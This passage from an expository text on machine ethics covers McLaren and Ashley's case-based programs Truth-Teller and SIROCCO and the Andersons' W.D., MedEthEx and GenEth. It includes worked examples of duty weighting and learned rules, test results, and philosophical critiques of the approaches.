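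The program then qualifies the reasons, which means working out what makes each of them stronger or weaker. It looks at how critical the consequences are, and at four further qualifiers: the trust and the duty in the relationship, whether the reason is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it. Reason $X$ is stronger than reason $Y$ if

$$\mathrm{crit}(X)>\mathrm{crit}(Y)\quad\text{or}\quad\big[\,q(X)>q(Y)\text{ for some }q,\ \text{and } q(X)\ge q(Y)\text{ for every }q\,\big],$$

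where $q$ ranges over the four qualifiers. Fairness comes out stronger for Victor, because a lawyer and client have a relationship of high trust and duty, while a coach has only an ordinary relationship with the players on other teams. The two reasons are equal in other respects.

This rule avoids numerical weights, but it can't always rank two reasons. If one is altruistic and the other involves more trust, and their consequences are equally critical, neither is stronger. Read literally, the definition also allows two reasons to be stronger than each other, when one has more critical consequences and the other has better qualifiers. These problems fit Ross's view that no simple formula can compare duties.

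Next, Truth-Teller selects the similarities and differences worth mentioning, and finally it turns them into prose. For Victor and Terry it argues both sides. Victor has a stronger basis for telling the truth because of his client's trust. Terry has a stronger basis because he would set children an example, because the benefit of silence is probably small, and because his motives for honesty are unselfish and principled. (One of Victor's motives is to gain goodwill for the future.)

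Truth-Teller handles some pairs of cases differently. In a third case, a wanted murderer asks Josh where the murderer's ex-wife lives. When the program compares Josh's case with Victor's, it reports that the two are hard to compare because a life is at stake in only one, and it gives no argument about which man has more reason to be truthful.

Truth-Teller's qualifiers work much like Dancy's intensifiers and attenuators. For example, the trust between a lawyer and client strengthens a reason for honesty but isn't a separate reason. But the comparison method has no equivalent of a disabler, so a reason can become weaker but never stops being a reason.

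McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists, including Strong, to grade the program's comparisons from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. The ethicists received 22 texts and knew that people had written some of them, but not which ones or how many. The program had produced 20 from randomly selected pairs of cases, and a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written the other two. In a further test, the ethicists graded five comparisons of Victor's case with other cases as a single set, on the same scale.

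| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Human writers, 2 pairs | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Truth-Teller, Victor's case against five others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

A human wrote the best text, but two of the program's texts scored higher than the other human text on every measure. Little can be concluded from this, because there were only two human texts and they compared different pairs of cases than the program's texts did, as McLaren and Ashley acknowledged. They attributed the higher scores in the last row partly to graders better understanding what the program was supposed to do.

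Several of the ethicists who graded the program complained that it never examined what would follow if the facts were slightly different. They also distrusted its abstract matches. One grader doubted that "enhancing professional status" and "realising a financial gain" had anything interesting in common just because both were classed as producing benefit. McLaren and Ashley suggested that the hierarchy might need a more specific link, or that people might usually look for exact matches when thinking about ethical dilemmas.

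### Encoding the apartment case

Truth-Teller compares reasons that somebody has already identified. With SIROCCO, McLaren tried to start from the facts instead, and to search a whole case base for the rules and earlier decisions relevant to them.

McLaren had unusually good source material in the opinions of NSPE's Board of Ethical Review. NSPE says it created the board in 1954 to give expert opinions on how its code applies to specific circumstances. The society's president appoints the board's seven licensed members, and the board has now issued more than 650 opinions. A typical opinion sets out the facts and one or more ethical questions, lists the relevant code provisions, discusses them, and reaches a conclusion. The discussions often refer to earlier opinions, and they contain the links between rules and facts that McLaren wanted.

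SIROCCO cannot read these opinions as ordinary prose, so a person has to translate the facts into a restricted language, which McLaren called the Ethics Transcription Language. It provides fixed types of actors, objects and events, and time expressions for ordering the events. The result is a fact chronology, a numbered list of short sentences. The person also marks the questioned fact, the act whose ethics are in doubt.

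Simplified, and in wording made up here, the apartment case might look like this:

1. The tenants sue the owner over defects in the building.
2. After 1, the owner's attorney hires the engineer to inspect the building.
3. After 2, the engineer discovers structural defects.
4. After 3, the engineer concludes that the defects endanger the tenants.
5. After 4, the engineer informs the attorney of the danger.
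6. After 5, the attorney instructs the engineer to keep the information confidential.
7. After 6, the engineer does not inform the tenants or the authorities. *(questioned fact)*

The order of events can matter a great deal. If the attorney had demanded confidentiality before the engineer took the job, someone might say that the engineer had given his word, or that he should have refused the job. If the engineer had instead informed the city first and the attorney had complained afterwards, the list would contain many of the same events but raise a different moral question. McLaren and Ashley (2011) returned to SIROCCO's treatment of time in *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?* because legal AI researchers were again becoming interested in representing cases as narratives.

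Encoders also need to be consistent. If one writes "discovers structural defects" and another writes "inspects the building and forms a concern", SIROCCO may miss a similarity that any engineer would see. McLaren and Ashley (1999) therefore built a web tool to help people enter cases consistently, and tested how sensitive the program's initial retrieval was to small variations in a case's description.

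### Finding and matching earlier cases

SIROCCO searches its case base in two stages, because a careful comparison with every stored case would take too long. If each of the seven facts above could match any of three facts in a stored case, or none, there would be up to $4^7 = 16{,}384$ combinations to consider for that case alone.

The quick search ignores structure. It finds every stored case that shares a fact with the new one, scores the matches and ranks the cases. A case about an engineer who discovers a hazard and stays silent will score well against the apartment case. A case about an engineer whose client's attorney hires him as a witness may also score well, even if it is about his fee.

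SIROCCO then tries to map each of the highest-ranking cases, as a whole, onto the new case. It uses A*, a standard search algorithm that builds a solution one piece at a time and works on the most promising partial solutions first. The mapping takes into account the order of events, and facts that are not identical can match if they belong to the same general type.

For example, in 1989 the board considered an engineer who had inspected the structure of an occupied apartment building for a client who wanted to sell it. The engineer had agreed to keep his report confidential. The structure was sound, but the client mentioned that the electrical and mechanical systems violated building codes. The engineer realised that the faults could injure the occupants and told the client so. He briefly mentioned the conversation in his report but informed nobody else. The board judged that he should have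 reported the violations to the public authorities.

A sensible mapping pairs the two engineers with each other and the occupants with the tenants. The 1989 client corresponds to the attorney, since each received the warning and wanted confidentiality. These pairings have to stay the same throughout, so the attorney shouldn't match the client when he hears about the danger and someone else when he demands silence. Structural defects and faulty wiring match only abstractly, as dangers to the people in a building.

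The two cases also differ in ways that may matter. The 1989 engineer had agreed to confidentiality beforehand, whereas the attorney in the apartment case imposed it afterwards. The 1989 engineer also lacked expertise in the faulty systems, while the apartment engineer had discovered the structural defects himself. On both points the apartment engineer has, if anything, less excuse for his silence. These differences lower a match score, even though they make the board's earlier conclusion more compelling in the new case. The formal accounts of when a past case binds distinguish differences by which side they favour.

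### Operationalizations

After finding similar stories, SIROCCO suggests rules using the extra information that the encoder took from the board's discussion of each stored case.

The most important kind of operationalization is an instantiation of a provision, which links the provision to the questioned fact, the other facts the board treated as critical, and the order in which they happened. In the 1989 case, the encoder might link the safety provision to four facts: a defect threatens the occupants, the engineer learns of it, he warns the client, and he tells no public authority. This link leaves out the client's plan to sell the building, though the plan is part of the story.

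This selection lets SIROCCO treat a fact as critical to one provision and irrelevant to another, even in the same case. With an ordinary similarity measure, like those in the toy examples earlier in this reference, a designer has to choose one weight for each feature and use it everywhere. If the facts behind the safety provision map well onto the apartment case, that is a reason for SIROCCO to suggest the provision, even if the rest of the story matches badly.

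Other operationalizations record how the board used several rules or cases together. The board may have held that one provision overrides another in the circumstances, grouped provisions that work together, or cited an earlier case either as analogous or to distinguish it. SIROCCO can therefore transfer to a new case both individual provisions and a conflict between them, along with the board's way of resolving it.

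For the apartment case, useful output would include the provisions on public safety, notification, loyalty to the client and confidentiality. It would also include a reference to the 1989 opinion, and possibly a note that safety could override confidentiality here. These are suggestions with references, and the user still has to check them.

McLaren published a sample of the program's output for a similar problem. A technician takes samples on a client's land and suspects that they contain hazardous waste, but his superior tells him not to mention his suspicion to the client. SIROCCO suggested provisions and earlier cases. Its output also indicated that the provisions on public safety might override the duty to act as the client's faithful agent, and cited a 1976 opinion in which the board had resolved such a conflict in the case of an engineer who found that a company's discharge was polluting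 a body of water.

### How close SIROCCO came to the board

McLaren tested SIROCCO by giving it the facts of cases that the board had already analysed and comparing its suggestions with the provisions and earlier cases that the board had cited. He measured the overlap with the F-measure, which combines precision and recall. Precision $P$ is the share of the program's suggestions that the board also cited, and recall $R$ is the share of the board's citations that the program suggested:

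$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the board cites five items and the program suggests five, of which one is correct, then $P$, $R$ and $F$ are all 0.2. A program can't get a good score by suggesting the whole code, which would make its precision very low, or by making only one safe suggestion, which would make its recall very low.

He compared SIROCCO with a version that didn't use the operationalizations, a full-text search engine called Managing Gigabytes, an extended version of that engine, and random selection. Strict scoring required exactly the provisions and cases that the board had chosen, while lenient scoring also gave credit for closely related ones.

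McLaren reported in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2006 that SIROCCO scored 0.21 on exact matches and 0.46 on the lenient measure. It was significantly more accurate than every other method tested except the extended search engine, where the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p=0.057$).

The comparison with SIROCCO's reduced version is the most useful for McLaren's thesis. Both versions worked from the same hand-encoded facts, so McLaren and Ashley concluded, rightly it seems, that the full version's advantage came from the record of how the board had connected rules to facts. The comparison with text search is less clear, because the extended search engine didn't need anyone to encode the facts, and the evidence that SIROCCO beat it was suggestive rather than conclusive.

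An exact score of 0.21 is low in absolute terms. McLaren acknowledged that SIROCCO didn't perform as well as an expert, but he thought the scores understated its usefulness. It often suggested arguably relevant provisions or cases that the board hadn't cited, and each one was counted as a mistake. His defence is reasonable, because two committees of experienced engineers might well agree on a verdict and cite different provisions for it. It would help to know how closely a second committee would match the board's citations, because that would be a fairer standard for the program than a perfect score of 1.

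The same consideration also limits what a high score could show. Some provisions come up constantly, so a program can predict that the board will cite "hold public safety paramount" without having found anything that would help an engineer decide. SIROCCO's test measures how well it anticipates the board's references, not whether engineers who use the program make better decisions or make them for better reasons.

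### Who encodes the facts?

Someone who knows the restricted language must encode every case that enters SIROCCO, and for every stored case someone must also work through the board's discussion and record its operationalizations. McLaren regarded this work as a serious practical obstacle. Lei, Babka and Garanito raise similar concerns in describing a program that advises on building foundations. Their paper appears in Althoff, Bergmann and Branting's conference volume *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development* (1999), which also contains McLaren and Ashley's paper on encoding. They point out that writing cases can take a lot of time and money, that novices tend to produce poor case libraries, and that people had begun to question the old claim that case-based reasoning removes the need for knowledge engineering.

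Language models have made part of this work much easier. From an opinion written in plain English, a model can draft a fact chronology and list the provisions that the board discussed. *Canary in the Mine* (2025) gives some idea of the scale now practical. It used language models to analyse 387 disciplinary cases that Quebec's engineering order handled between 2010 and 2024, looking for recurring kinds of misconduct that engineering courses might address.

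That study concerned disciplinary complaints, not the NSPE board's advisory opinions, and finding themes is easier than the encoding SIROCCO requires. A model can correctly label the apartment case "public safety" without identifying which facts the board relied on or that the attorney's instruction came after the discovery. Someone using a model as an encoder would want to check these details against a sample of human encodings and test whether small changes in wording altered the result, as McLaren and Ashley did for SIROCCO's retrieval.

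A language model might also do without the restricted language and compare the opinions directly. McLaren's comparison with text search is more than twenty years old, and the results for Managing Gigabytes don't show how well a current model would do. Simply repeating his test could be misleading, because the society publishes its opinions online and the board's answers may well be in the model's training data. A fair test would use opinions published after the training data ends, or new cases that engineers had analysed without publishing the results.

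Making cases easier to encode doesn't remove another difficulty. The facts in a published opinion were selected by people who already knew what question they were answering. The board reports that the tenants' lawsuit didn't mention the structural defects, and leaves out the colour of the building. An engineer still working on such a job has a contract, some photographs, several awkward phone calls to go on and perhaps a suspicion about a beam. He has to notice that the beam matters before he can enter it as a fact or mention it to a language model.

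The stolen book example raised the same problem. If the person encoding a new case omits a fact because nobody thought to ask about it, neither stage of SIROCCO's search can recover it. The program may still help indirectly, since reading a similar opinion can remind an engineer to find out whether anyone has told the tenants. Dancy would approve of this use of a case.

### One board's judgement

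SIROCCO also inherits the strengths and weaknesses of the board's opinions. The board's past citations are a good guide to its future ones if it treats similar cases alike. But when the board changes its mind, the case base contains both the old view and the new one, and a case with closely matching facts may lead the user to the outdated view. The society has also revised its code, so some opinions apply wording that is no longer in it. An encoder can update the provision numbers, but can't be sure that the board would have reached the same conclusion under the new wording.

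Extensional definition makes this dependence hard to avoid. If the board's applications fix what a provision means, it is hard to say that the board applied the provision wrongly. Yet engineers do say this, sometimes with good arguments, such as that the board overlooked a fact or contradicted an earlier opinion. A more modest version of McLaren's thesis survives this objection. In this version, the board's decisions are the best available evidence of what its provisions require, but they can be mistaken. SIROCCO needs only the modest version, because it treats the cases it retrieves as material for an argument.

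The board's authority is also limited to NSPE members, who have agreed to a common code that the board interprets. No comparable body decides whether Victor should admit his inexperience or whether someone should stop at the accident in Ross's example. A designer who wanted a SIROCCO for everyday morality would have to choose whose past decisions to put in the case base, and that choice would determine much of what the program suggested.

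### Why SIROCCO gives no verdict

McLaren chose not to make SIROCCO announce that the apartment engineer acted unethically, although this would have been easy because the program retrieves the board's conclusions along with its cases. He believed that reaching an ethical conclusion is the obligation of a human decision-maker. He added that even if his programs could reach correct conclusions by themselves, letting them propose decisions would oversimplify people's obligations and assume too much about the best form of ethical reasoning. He wanted programs to supply relevant information and stimulate people's moral imagination, and he later planned a tutoring system for ethics students.

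This fits how both of his programs work. Truth-Teller produces one argument that Victor has the stronger reason to be honest and another that Terry does, and a student who reads both still has to make up her mind. SIROCCO's warning that safety may override confidentiality leaves the engineer to decide whether it does in his case.

In practice, giving an engineer information is closer to giving him a verdict than McLaren's position suggests. If he asks about the apartment building and the program returns an opinion about another apartment building, in which the board condemned an engineer's silence, he will have little doubt about what it implies. If he is in a hurry, he may copy the conclusion. But he can at least see where it came from, and the attorney can argue with him about whether the cases are alike.

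McLaren chose not to have SIROCCO make decisions, which also limits where it can be used. An engineer has time to read the past opinions it retrieves and consult a colleague before deciding. But a robot that has to act at once, without a person to read the opinions, needs a way to turn the retrieved cases into a decision, which SIROCCO lacks. Arkin considered the program for his armed robots but gave case-based reasoning no part in the decision to fire.

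## W.D. and its successors: learning the balance of duties from cases

The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wanted to build a program that works out which action is right, which McLaren had declined to do. They described their first two attempts in papers from 2004 and 2005. Jeremy, named after Jeremy Bentham, follows a single principle. W.D., named after Ross, weighs his seven duties and learns from cases how much each should count.

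### Jeremy

Jeremy's principle is hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain the procedure. For each action, the user names the people it affects and estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each would feel, and how likely this is. Jeremy converts the first estimate into a number $p$ from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and the second into a number $q$, which is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It then adds up the products:

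$$\text{net pleasure}(A)=\sum_i p_i\,q_i$$

Anderson and Anderson give an example of a dilemma in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*. A woman, here called Nina, has promised her elderly parents to clean out their gutters today. As she is leaving, a friend rings to say her car has broken down and reminds Nina that she owes her a favour.

The estimates here are invented. Fetching the friend would very likely please her a lot (2 × 0.8) and might somewhat annoy the parents (−1 × 0.5), for a total of 1.1. Cleaning the gutters would very likely please the parents somewhat (1 × 0.8) and upset the friend a lot (−2 × 0.8), for a total of −0.8. Jeremy therefore recommends fetching the friend. The calculation leaves out the favour that Nina owes. It counts the promise only because the parents might be annoyed, so the promise would have made no difference if they had forgotten it.

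Anderson and colleagues thought a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person can, because it calculates strictly and impartially, but they doubted the theory itself. They wanted a theory to be consistent, give an answer in every dilemma, be practical, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. In their view, utilitarianism fails only the last requirement, but fails it badly, since it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, add that utilitarianism also ignores what people deserve for their past behaviour.

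Ross's theory does better here. Promises and favours count in their own right, and the duty not to harm people is separate from the duty to benefit them and stronger than it. But Ross left the final verdict to perception, which a machine doesn't have. Anderson and colleagues thought this unsatisfactory for people too, because anyone can excuse what she wants to do by declaring that the duty supporting it outweighs the others.

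They also called Ross's theory inconsistent, because one duty could make an act right while another made it wrong. This is unfair to Ross, whose duties only count for or against an act and so can conflict without contradiction. Their other complaint, that the theory often gives no answer, is correct. A programmer who wants to use Ross's duties has to supply a decision procedure that Ross thought nobody could give.

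### How W.D. learns weights

W.D. asks the user how far each possible action satisfies or violates each of the seven duties. The scale runs from +2 for a duty very much satisfied, through 0 for a duty not involved, to −2 for a duty very much violated. If $d_i(A)$ is the level of duty $i$ for action $A$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that duty, the action's total is

$$T(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i\,d_i(A)$$

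and W.D. recommends the action with the highest total. While somebody is training the program, she also enters the action she thinks right. If W.D. prefers a different one, it changes the weights so that its totals move towards her verdict.

Nina's dilemma can illustrate this. The levels are again invented, every weight starts at 1, and the illustration uses a simple textbook rule for correcting weights after a mistake:

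$$w_i \leftarrow w_i+0.1\,\big[d_i(\text{right action})-d_i(\text{recommended action})\big]$$

A duty gains weight if the right action satisfies it better than the recommended action, and loses weight if the right action satisfies it less well. Suppose the trainer believes that Nina should fetch her friend. The case involves only three of the seven duties.

| Action | Fidelity | Gratitude | Beneficence | First total | Total after the update |
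|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the gutters | +2 | −1 | +1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Fetch the friend | −2 | +1 | +2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

With every weight set to 1, W.D. recommends the gutters. The trainer disagrees, so W.D. lowers the weight of fidelity to 0.6 and raises gratitude to 1.2 and beneficence to 1.1. With these new weights, the total for the friend is higher.

But the new weights also apply to everyone else, including the nurse whose hospital judged that she was wrong to leave her shift to help at a road crash. Suppose that staying scores +2 for fidelity and −1 for beneficence, and leaving scores −2 and +2. With equal weights, W.D. would have recommended staying, by 1 to 0. With the weights learned from the gutters case, it would recommend leaving, by 1.0 to 0.1.

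The trainer can also enter the nurse's case and let the program alternate between the two cases until it gets both right. This takes four more corrections. The final weights are 0.6 for fidelity, 1.6 for gratitude and 0.7 for beneficence. Gratitude now counts for more than twice as much as fidelity, though nobody who judged these cases believed that it does.

The trainer could also have avoided the first mistake without changing any weights. If she thought the gutters could easily wait, she might have scored the promise as +1 and −1 instead of +2 and −2, and W.D. would have recommended fetching the friend straight away. A trainer can express the same moral opinion through the levels or the weights, but only the weights carry over to the next case.

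### Why the weights had to go

The next program, MedEthEx, advises on one kind of medical dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment to a competent adult, who has refused it. The health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Anderson and colleagues took three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure, such as lack of money, and of inner constraints, such as pain or irrational fear.

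They counted 18 possible cases. The treatment might prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm, and it might improve the patient's life not at all, somewhat or significantly. The patient's refusal might or might not be fully autonomous. They took the right answers from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from Susan Anderson herself, whose views they thought reflected a general consensus.

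They trained the program on four of these cases. For each duty, the table gives the right action's level minus the wrong action's, so a negative number means the wrong action scored higher on that duty.

| Patient | Right action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
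| Refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Has incurable cancer, has convinced himself that he is free of it, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Refuses simple surgery for a large growth on his face, apparently because he is depressed | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

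Anderson and colleagues had concluded by then that linear weights, like W.D.'s, were not expressive enough to capture how duties relate to each other. Their four training cases are enough to prove it. Let $n$, $b$ and $a$ be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. A weighted sum gets all four cases right only if

$$
\begin{aligned}
3a &> 4(n+b) && \text{(antibiotic)}\\
a &> b && \text{(virus)}\\
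n+b &> a && \text{(cancer)}\\
2b &> a && \text{(growth)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The antibiotic and cancer cases together require $3a>4a$, so $a$ must be negative, but the virus and growth cases together require $2a>a$, so $a$ must be positive. No amount of training can therefore find weights that fit all of these cases.

These verdicts are hard to explain with a single weight for autonomy. The doctor must respect a fully autonomous refusal even if the patient will die, but if the refusal falls a little short of full autonomy, even a modest harm justifies another conversation. The weight would have to be very large to explain the antibiotic case and fairly small to explain the cancer case.

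### The rules MedEthEx learned

The team used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules covering the positive examples and excluding the negative ones. Each of the four training cases was a positive example of one action being preferable to another, and swapping the two actions gave a negative example.

Write $\Delta_n$, $\Delta_b$ and $\Delta_a$ for the first action's level on each duty minus the second's. MedEthEx learned that the first action is preferable if at least one of these lines is true:

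$$
\begin{aligned}
1.\quad & \Delta_a\ge 3\\
2.\quad & \Delta_n\ge -1,\ \ \Delta_b\ge -3\ \text{ and }\ \Delta_a\ge -1\\
3.\quad & \Delta_n\ge 1\ \text{ and }\ \Delta_a\ge -2\\
4.\quad & \Delta_b\ge 3\ \text{ and }\ \Delta_a\ge -2
\end{aligned}
$$

For these 18 cases, the four lines amount to a principle that a doctor could remember. She should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate non-maleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. Anderson and Anderson believe that nobody had stated this principle before, although the experts' judgements implied it.

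They also describe a patient who can serve as a test case. His religion forbids medicine, he understands the consequences, and he refuses an antibiotic that would probably prevent some mild complications. Accepting his refusal scores −1 for non-maleficence, −1 for beneficence and +2 for autonomy, and trying again to change his mind scores +1, +1 and −1. The differences in favour of accepting are −2, −2 and +3. Line 1 is true of these differences, so the doctor should accept the refusal. None of the lines is true of trying again, whose differences are +2, +2 and −3.

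Suppose the patient has no religious objection but has read that antibiotics cause blindness. The refusal is no longer fully autonomous, so accepting it scores only +1 for autonomy. The differences in favour of trying again are now +2, +2 and −2, and line 3 is true. The doctor should talk to him again, although the stakes for his health have not changed.

Four cases were enough to settle the other 14, but 12 of those 14 needed no machine learning. Anderson and colleagues call it common sense that a verdict in favour of an action carries over to a new case if every duty favours the action at least as strongly there. For example, if a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal of treatment when the patient will die, she should also accept one when the only consequence is a longer cold.

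In the remaining two cases, the refusal isn't fully autonomous, and the treatment would prevent some harm in one and severe harm in the other but wouldn't otherwise improve the patient's life. MedEthEx recommended trying again in both, because its learning method favours rules with few conditions and the training cases didn't require line 3 to mention beneficence. A more cautious method could have learned that the doctor should try again only if the patient stands to both avoid harm and gain some benefit.

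This weakens one of the team's conclusions. They said the learned principle supports Ross's claim that non-maleficence is weightier than beneficence, since any preventable harm justifies a challenge, whereas a loss of benefit must be large to justify one. But no training case involved harm without a loss of benefit. The asymmetry comes from the program's extrapolation to two cases. The ethicists agreed with it there, but they could have been asked about those two patients directly.

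The choice of training cases mattered too. Somebody had to realise that the virus case, which combines a small benefit with a muddled refusal, was useful to include. It is the case that stops the program from telling doctors to argue with patients when hardly anything is at stake.

### GenEth and the eldercare robot

In MedEthEx, people had chosen the duties and their levels in advance. The Andersons' later program, GenEth, develops them in conversation with an ethicist. The ethicist describes a case and says which ethically relevant features, such as harm or benefit, each action has and to what degree. The program infers a duty to minimise or maximise each feature, and learns a principle of the same form as MedEthEx's. *GENETH*, the paper on the program, says that such principles should come from a "revisable consensus of ethicists".

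The method can reveal when a description is not detailed enough. If two dilemmas have the same level on every duty but the ethicist judges them differently, she has to name a feature that distinguishes them or ask for a finer scale. This would have revealed the problem of the stolen book if someone had entered both the case of the ordinary loan and the case of the stolen book.

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson present a principle that GenEth produced for a robot that reminds people to take their medicine. When somebody refuses, the robot must decide whether to notify an overseer. In one case, staying silent violates the duty to minimise harm by one degree and satisfies the duty to respect autonomy by one degree, and notifying does the reverse. Notifying is therefore 2 better on harm and 2 worse on autonomy. Under the learned principle, the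 robot notifies the overseer if doing so is at least 1 better on harm or at least 3 better on benefit, so it notifies in this case.

This principle has no clause corresponding to line 1 of MedEthEx's. The robot would still report a resident who refused on settled religious grounds if he stood to come to harm. This may be right, since the robot is only telling somebody and isn't arguing with him, but the two principles treat autonomy differently, and a designer who used one for the other's job would get some wrong answers.

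The robot ranks its possible actions by the principle and performs one of the highest-ranked. The Andersons imagine a day in the life of such a robot in a care home. It charges its batteries until helping residents becomes more important, then offers drinks and carries messages. It stops to fetch a nurse for a resident in distress. When a man who is busy talking puts off his medicine, the robot accepts the delay. Later, when he ignores a second reminder and a doctor has said that he will soon be in a lot of pain, it tells a nurse.

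They built a prototype of this design on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. The principle is easier to supply than the other information the robot needs, which is the current level of every duty for every action. In the story, the robot relies on the doctor's word to know that the man will be in pain. With MedEthEx, a health worker supplied such facts by answering questions.

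To test GenEth's principles, the Andersons used what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which measures how often ethicists and the machine give the same answers. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains, and 123 of their 140 answers, or about 88%, matched the program's.

That figure somewhat overstates the program's performance. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without her, the agreement is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. Some of the questions also came from the cases used to train the principles, and agreement on those is little evidence of how well the principles generalise. However, the ethicists disagreed with one another on some questions, so no program could have matched them all. The result is still better evidence than any available for W.D., and it shows that philosophers outside the project mostly accepted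 these principles' verdicts.

Other researchers have continued to work with learned rules. Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini and Francesca Lisi combined inductive logic programming with answer set programming, a form of logic programming that handles exceptions well, to learn rules for judging the ethics of replies in online customer service. According to their list of projects, Anderson and Anderson moved on to explaining a robot's choices and, from 2020, to incorporating public opinion in policy decisions.

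### Is W.D. case-based?

W.D. learns from cases but doesn't use them when it decides. If every training case were deleted after the last correction, W.D. would still give Nina the same advice, because the advice depends only on seven duties and their weights. SIROCCO, by contrast, would have nothing to retrieve without its cases. The four-step cycle of case-based reasoning includes retrieving a past case and adapting its solution, and W.D. does neither.

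So W.D. is case-based in that it learns from cases, but it decides by applying principles. The Andersons describe their later work similarly, as "case-supported principle-based behavior". They argue that a list of every pair of actions, with the better one marked, would be too long to write down, so a machine needs a general rule that compares actions by a few features. This is almost the opposite of McLaren's reasoning, since he thought that engineers learn what a rule means from a growing list of its applications.

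Each clause of a GenEth principle came from particular training cases, so a designer can trace the robot's choice back to the clause that produced it and then to those cases. A nurse who thinks the robot was wrong to report a resident could look up the case and argue that her resident is different. But she would be doing this after the robot had already made its choice by applying the clause.

W.D. adds up weighted duties, much as in the kitchen-scales model that Dancy rejects. MedEthEx is slightly closer to his view, since under line 1 a full and free refusal prevents even a severe harm from affecting the verdict. Each duty still has a fixed direction, so preventing harm can become irrelevant to the verdict but can never count against an action.

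### Does the method only codify intuitions?

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim object that the Andersons' approach only codifies intuitions. People's intuitions conflict, and even when experts agree, summarizing their intuitions does not show that they are right. Hooker and Kim would rather derive principles from the requirement that reasons be coherent. In their view, anyone who acts for a reason is committed to a conditional of the form "if these facts hold, do this", which suits machines because it resembles an instruction. The test is whether the reason remains coherent when everyone who has it acts on it.

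Kant's false promise is the standard example. A man wants to borrow money and plans to promise repayment, knowing he won't repay. If everybody in his position did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and the plan would not work. The plan therefore fails the test, and showing this doesn't require an ethicist's intuitions. Hooker and Kim express their principles in formal logic and claim that their approach gives a better account of when to respect autonomy.

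Agreement among experts is not a justification. Doctors were once far more paternalistic than they are now. If MedEthEx had learned from the experts of that time, it might well have produced a principle that the doctor should always try again to change the patient's mind, and that principle would have fitted its training cases just as perfectly.

The Andersons can reply that their method comes from Rawls, who did not treat intuitions as final. In reflective equilibrium, a person generalises from her judgements about cases, tests the result on further cases, and goes back and forth until principles and judgements agree. A learned principle helps her because she can read it and decide whether she believes it, which nobody could do with a vague sense of what the experts would say.

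But in the training the Andersons describe, the ethicist's verdicts mostly stay fixed. The program changes the principle when a verdict conflicts with it, and the ethicist looks for a missing feature or a finer scale when two verdicts conflict. Rawls's method also allows her to conclude that one of her verdicts was a mistake, perhaps because she had been thinking of a rude patient. The Andersons say that a framework should allow for updates as opinion changes, so an ethicist could correct a training case and run the program again. But she has to decide to do this, and a program that adjusts to whatever she says gives her little reason to reconsider.

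Hooker and Kim don't get rid of intuitions entirely either. Somebody has to decide how to describe the reason under test. A doctor's reason might be that her patient is refusing treatment, or that he is refusing it because of a false rumour, and the test may give different results for each. And if something monstrous passed the test, most people would conclude that the test was wrong. They would then be using intuitions about cases to check the theory, which isn't very different from how the Andersons use them.

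### Which experts, and which numbers?

The method needs experts who agree, and Anderson and Anderson give three replies to the worry that they don't. First, most ethicists reject relativism, and disputes over issues such as abortion distract from how much is settled, for example that slavery is wrong. Second, spelling out the features of a dilemma and their intensities may resolve a disagreement, or at least show exactly where it lies. Third, machines should probably not act in matters where ethicists have not reached a consensus, even if some people would like them to.

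The third reply is the best because it turns a weakness of the method into a limit on its use. It also rules out many uses, since anyone who adopts it has to show that there is a consensus in the machine's actual domain. Citing two bioethicists and a member of the project is far from enough, though bioethics has more agreement than most fields. A larger group of ethicists could still share the same blind spots. The project on public opinion would draw on other people's judgements, but a majority can also be wrong, for example about slavery.

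Critics also often object to the numbers. It is hard to see why severe harm should be exactly twice as bad as some harm, or why a user should score a broken promise −2 and not −1. In W.D., such choices can change the verdict, as they did for Nina, and can even determine whether suitable weights exist. If MedEthEx had scored acceptance of a fully autonomous refusal as +7 instead of +2 for the same patients, then weights of 1.1 for non-maleficence, 0.75 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would have got all 18 cases right.

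Rules with thresholds are less sensitive. With the +7, MedEthEx's four lines would still give the right answer in all 18 cases. The levels mainly rank cases, and most people can tell severe harm from some harm even if they can't say how much worse it is. MedEthEx also asks the health worker concrete questions and works out the levels from her answers, so she doesn't have to invent them. Two health workers may still disagree about whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and in this domain the verdict often depends on that judgment.

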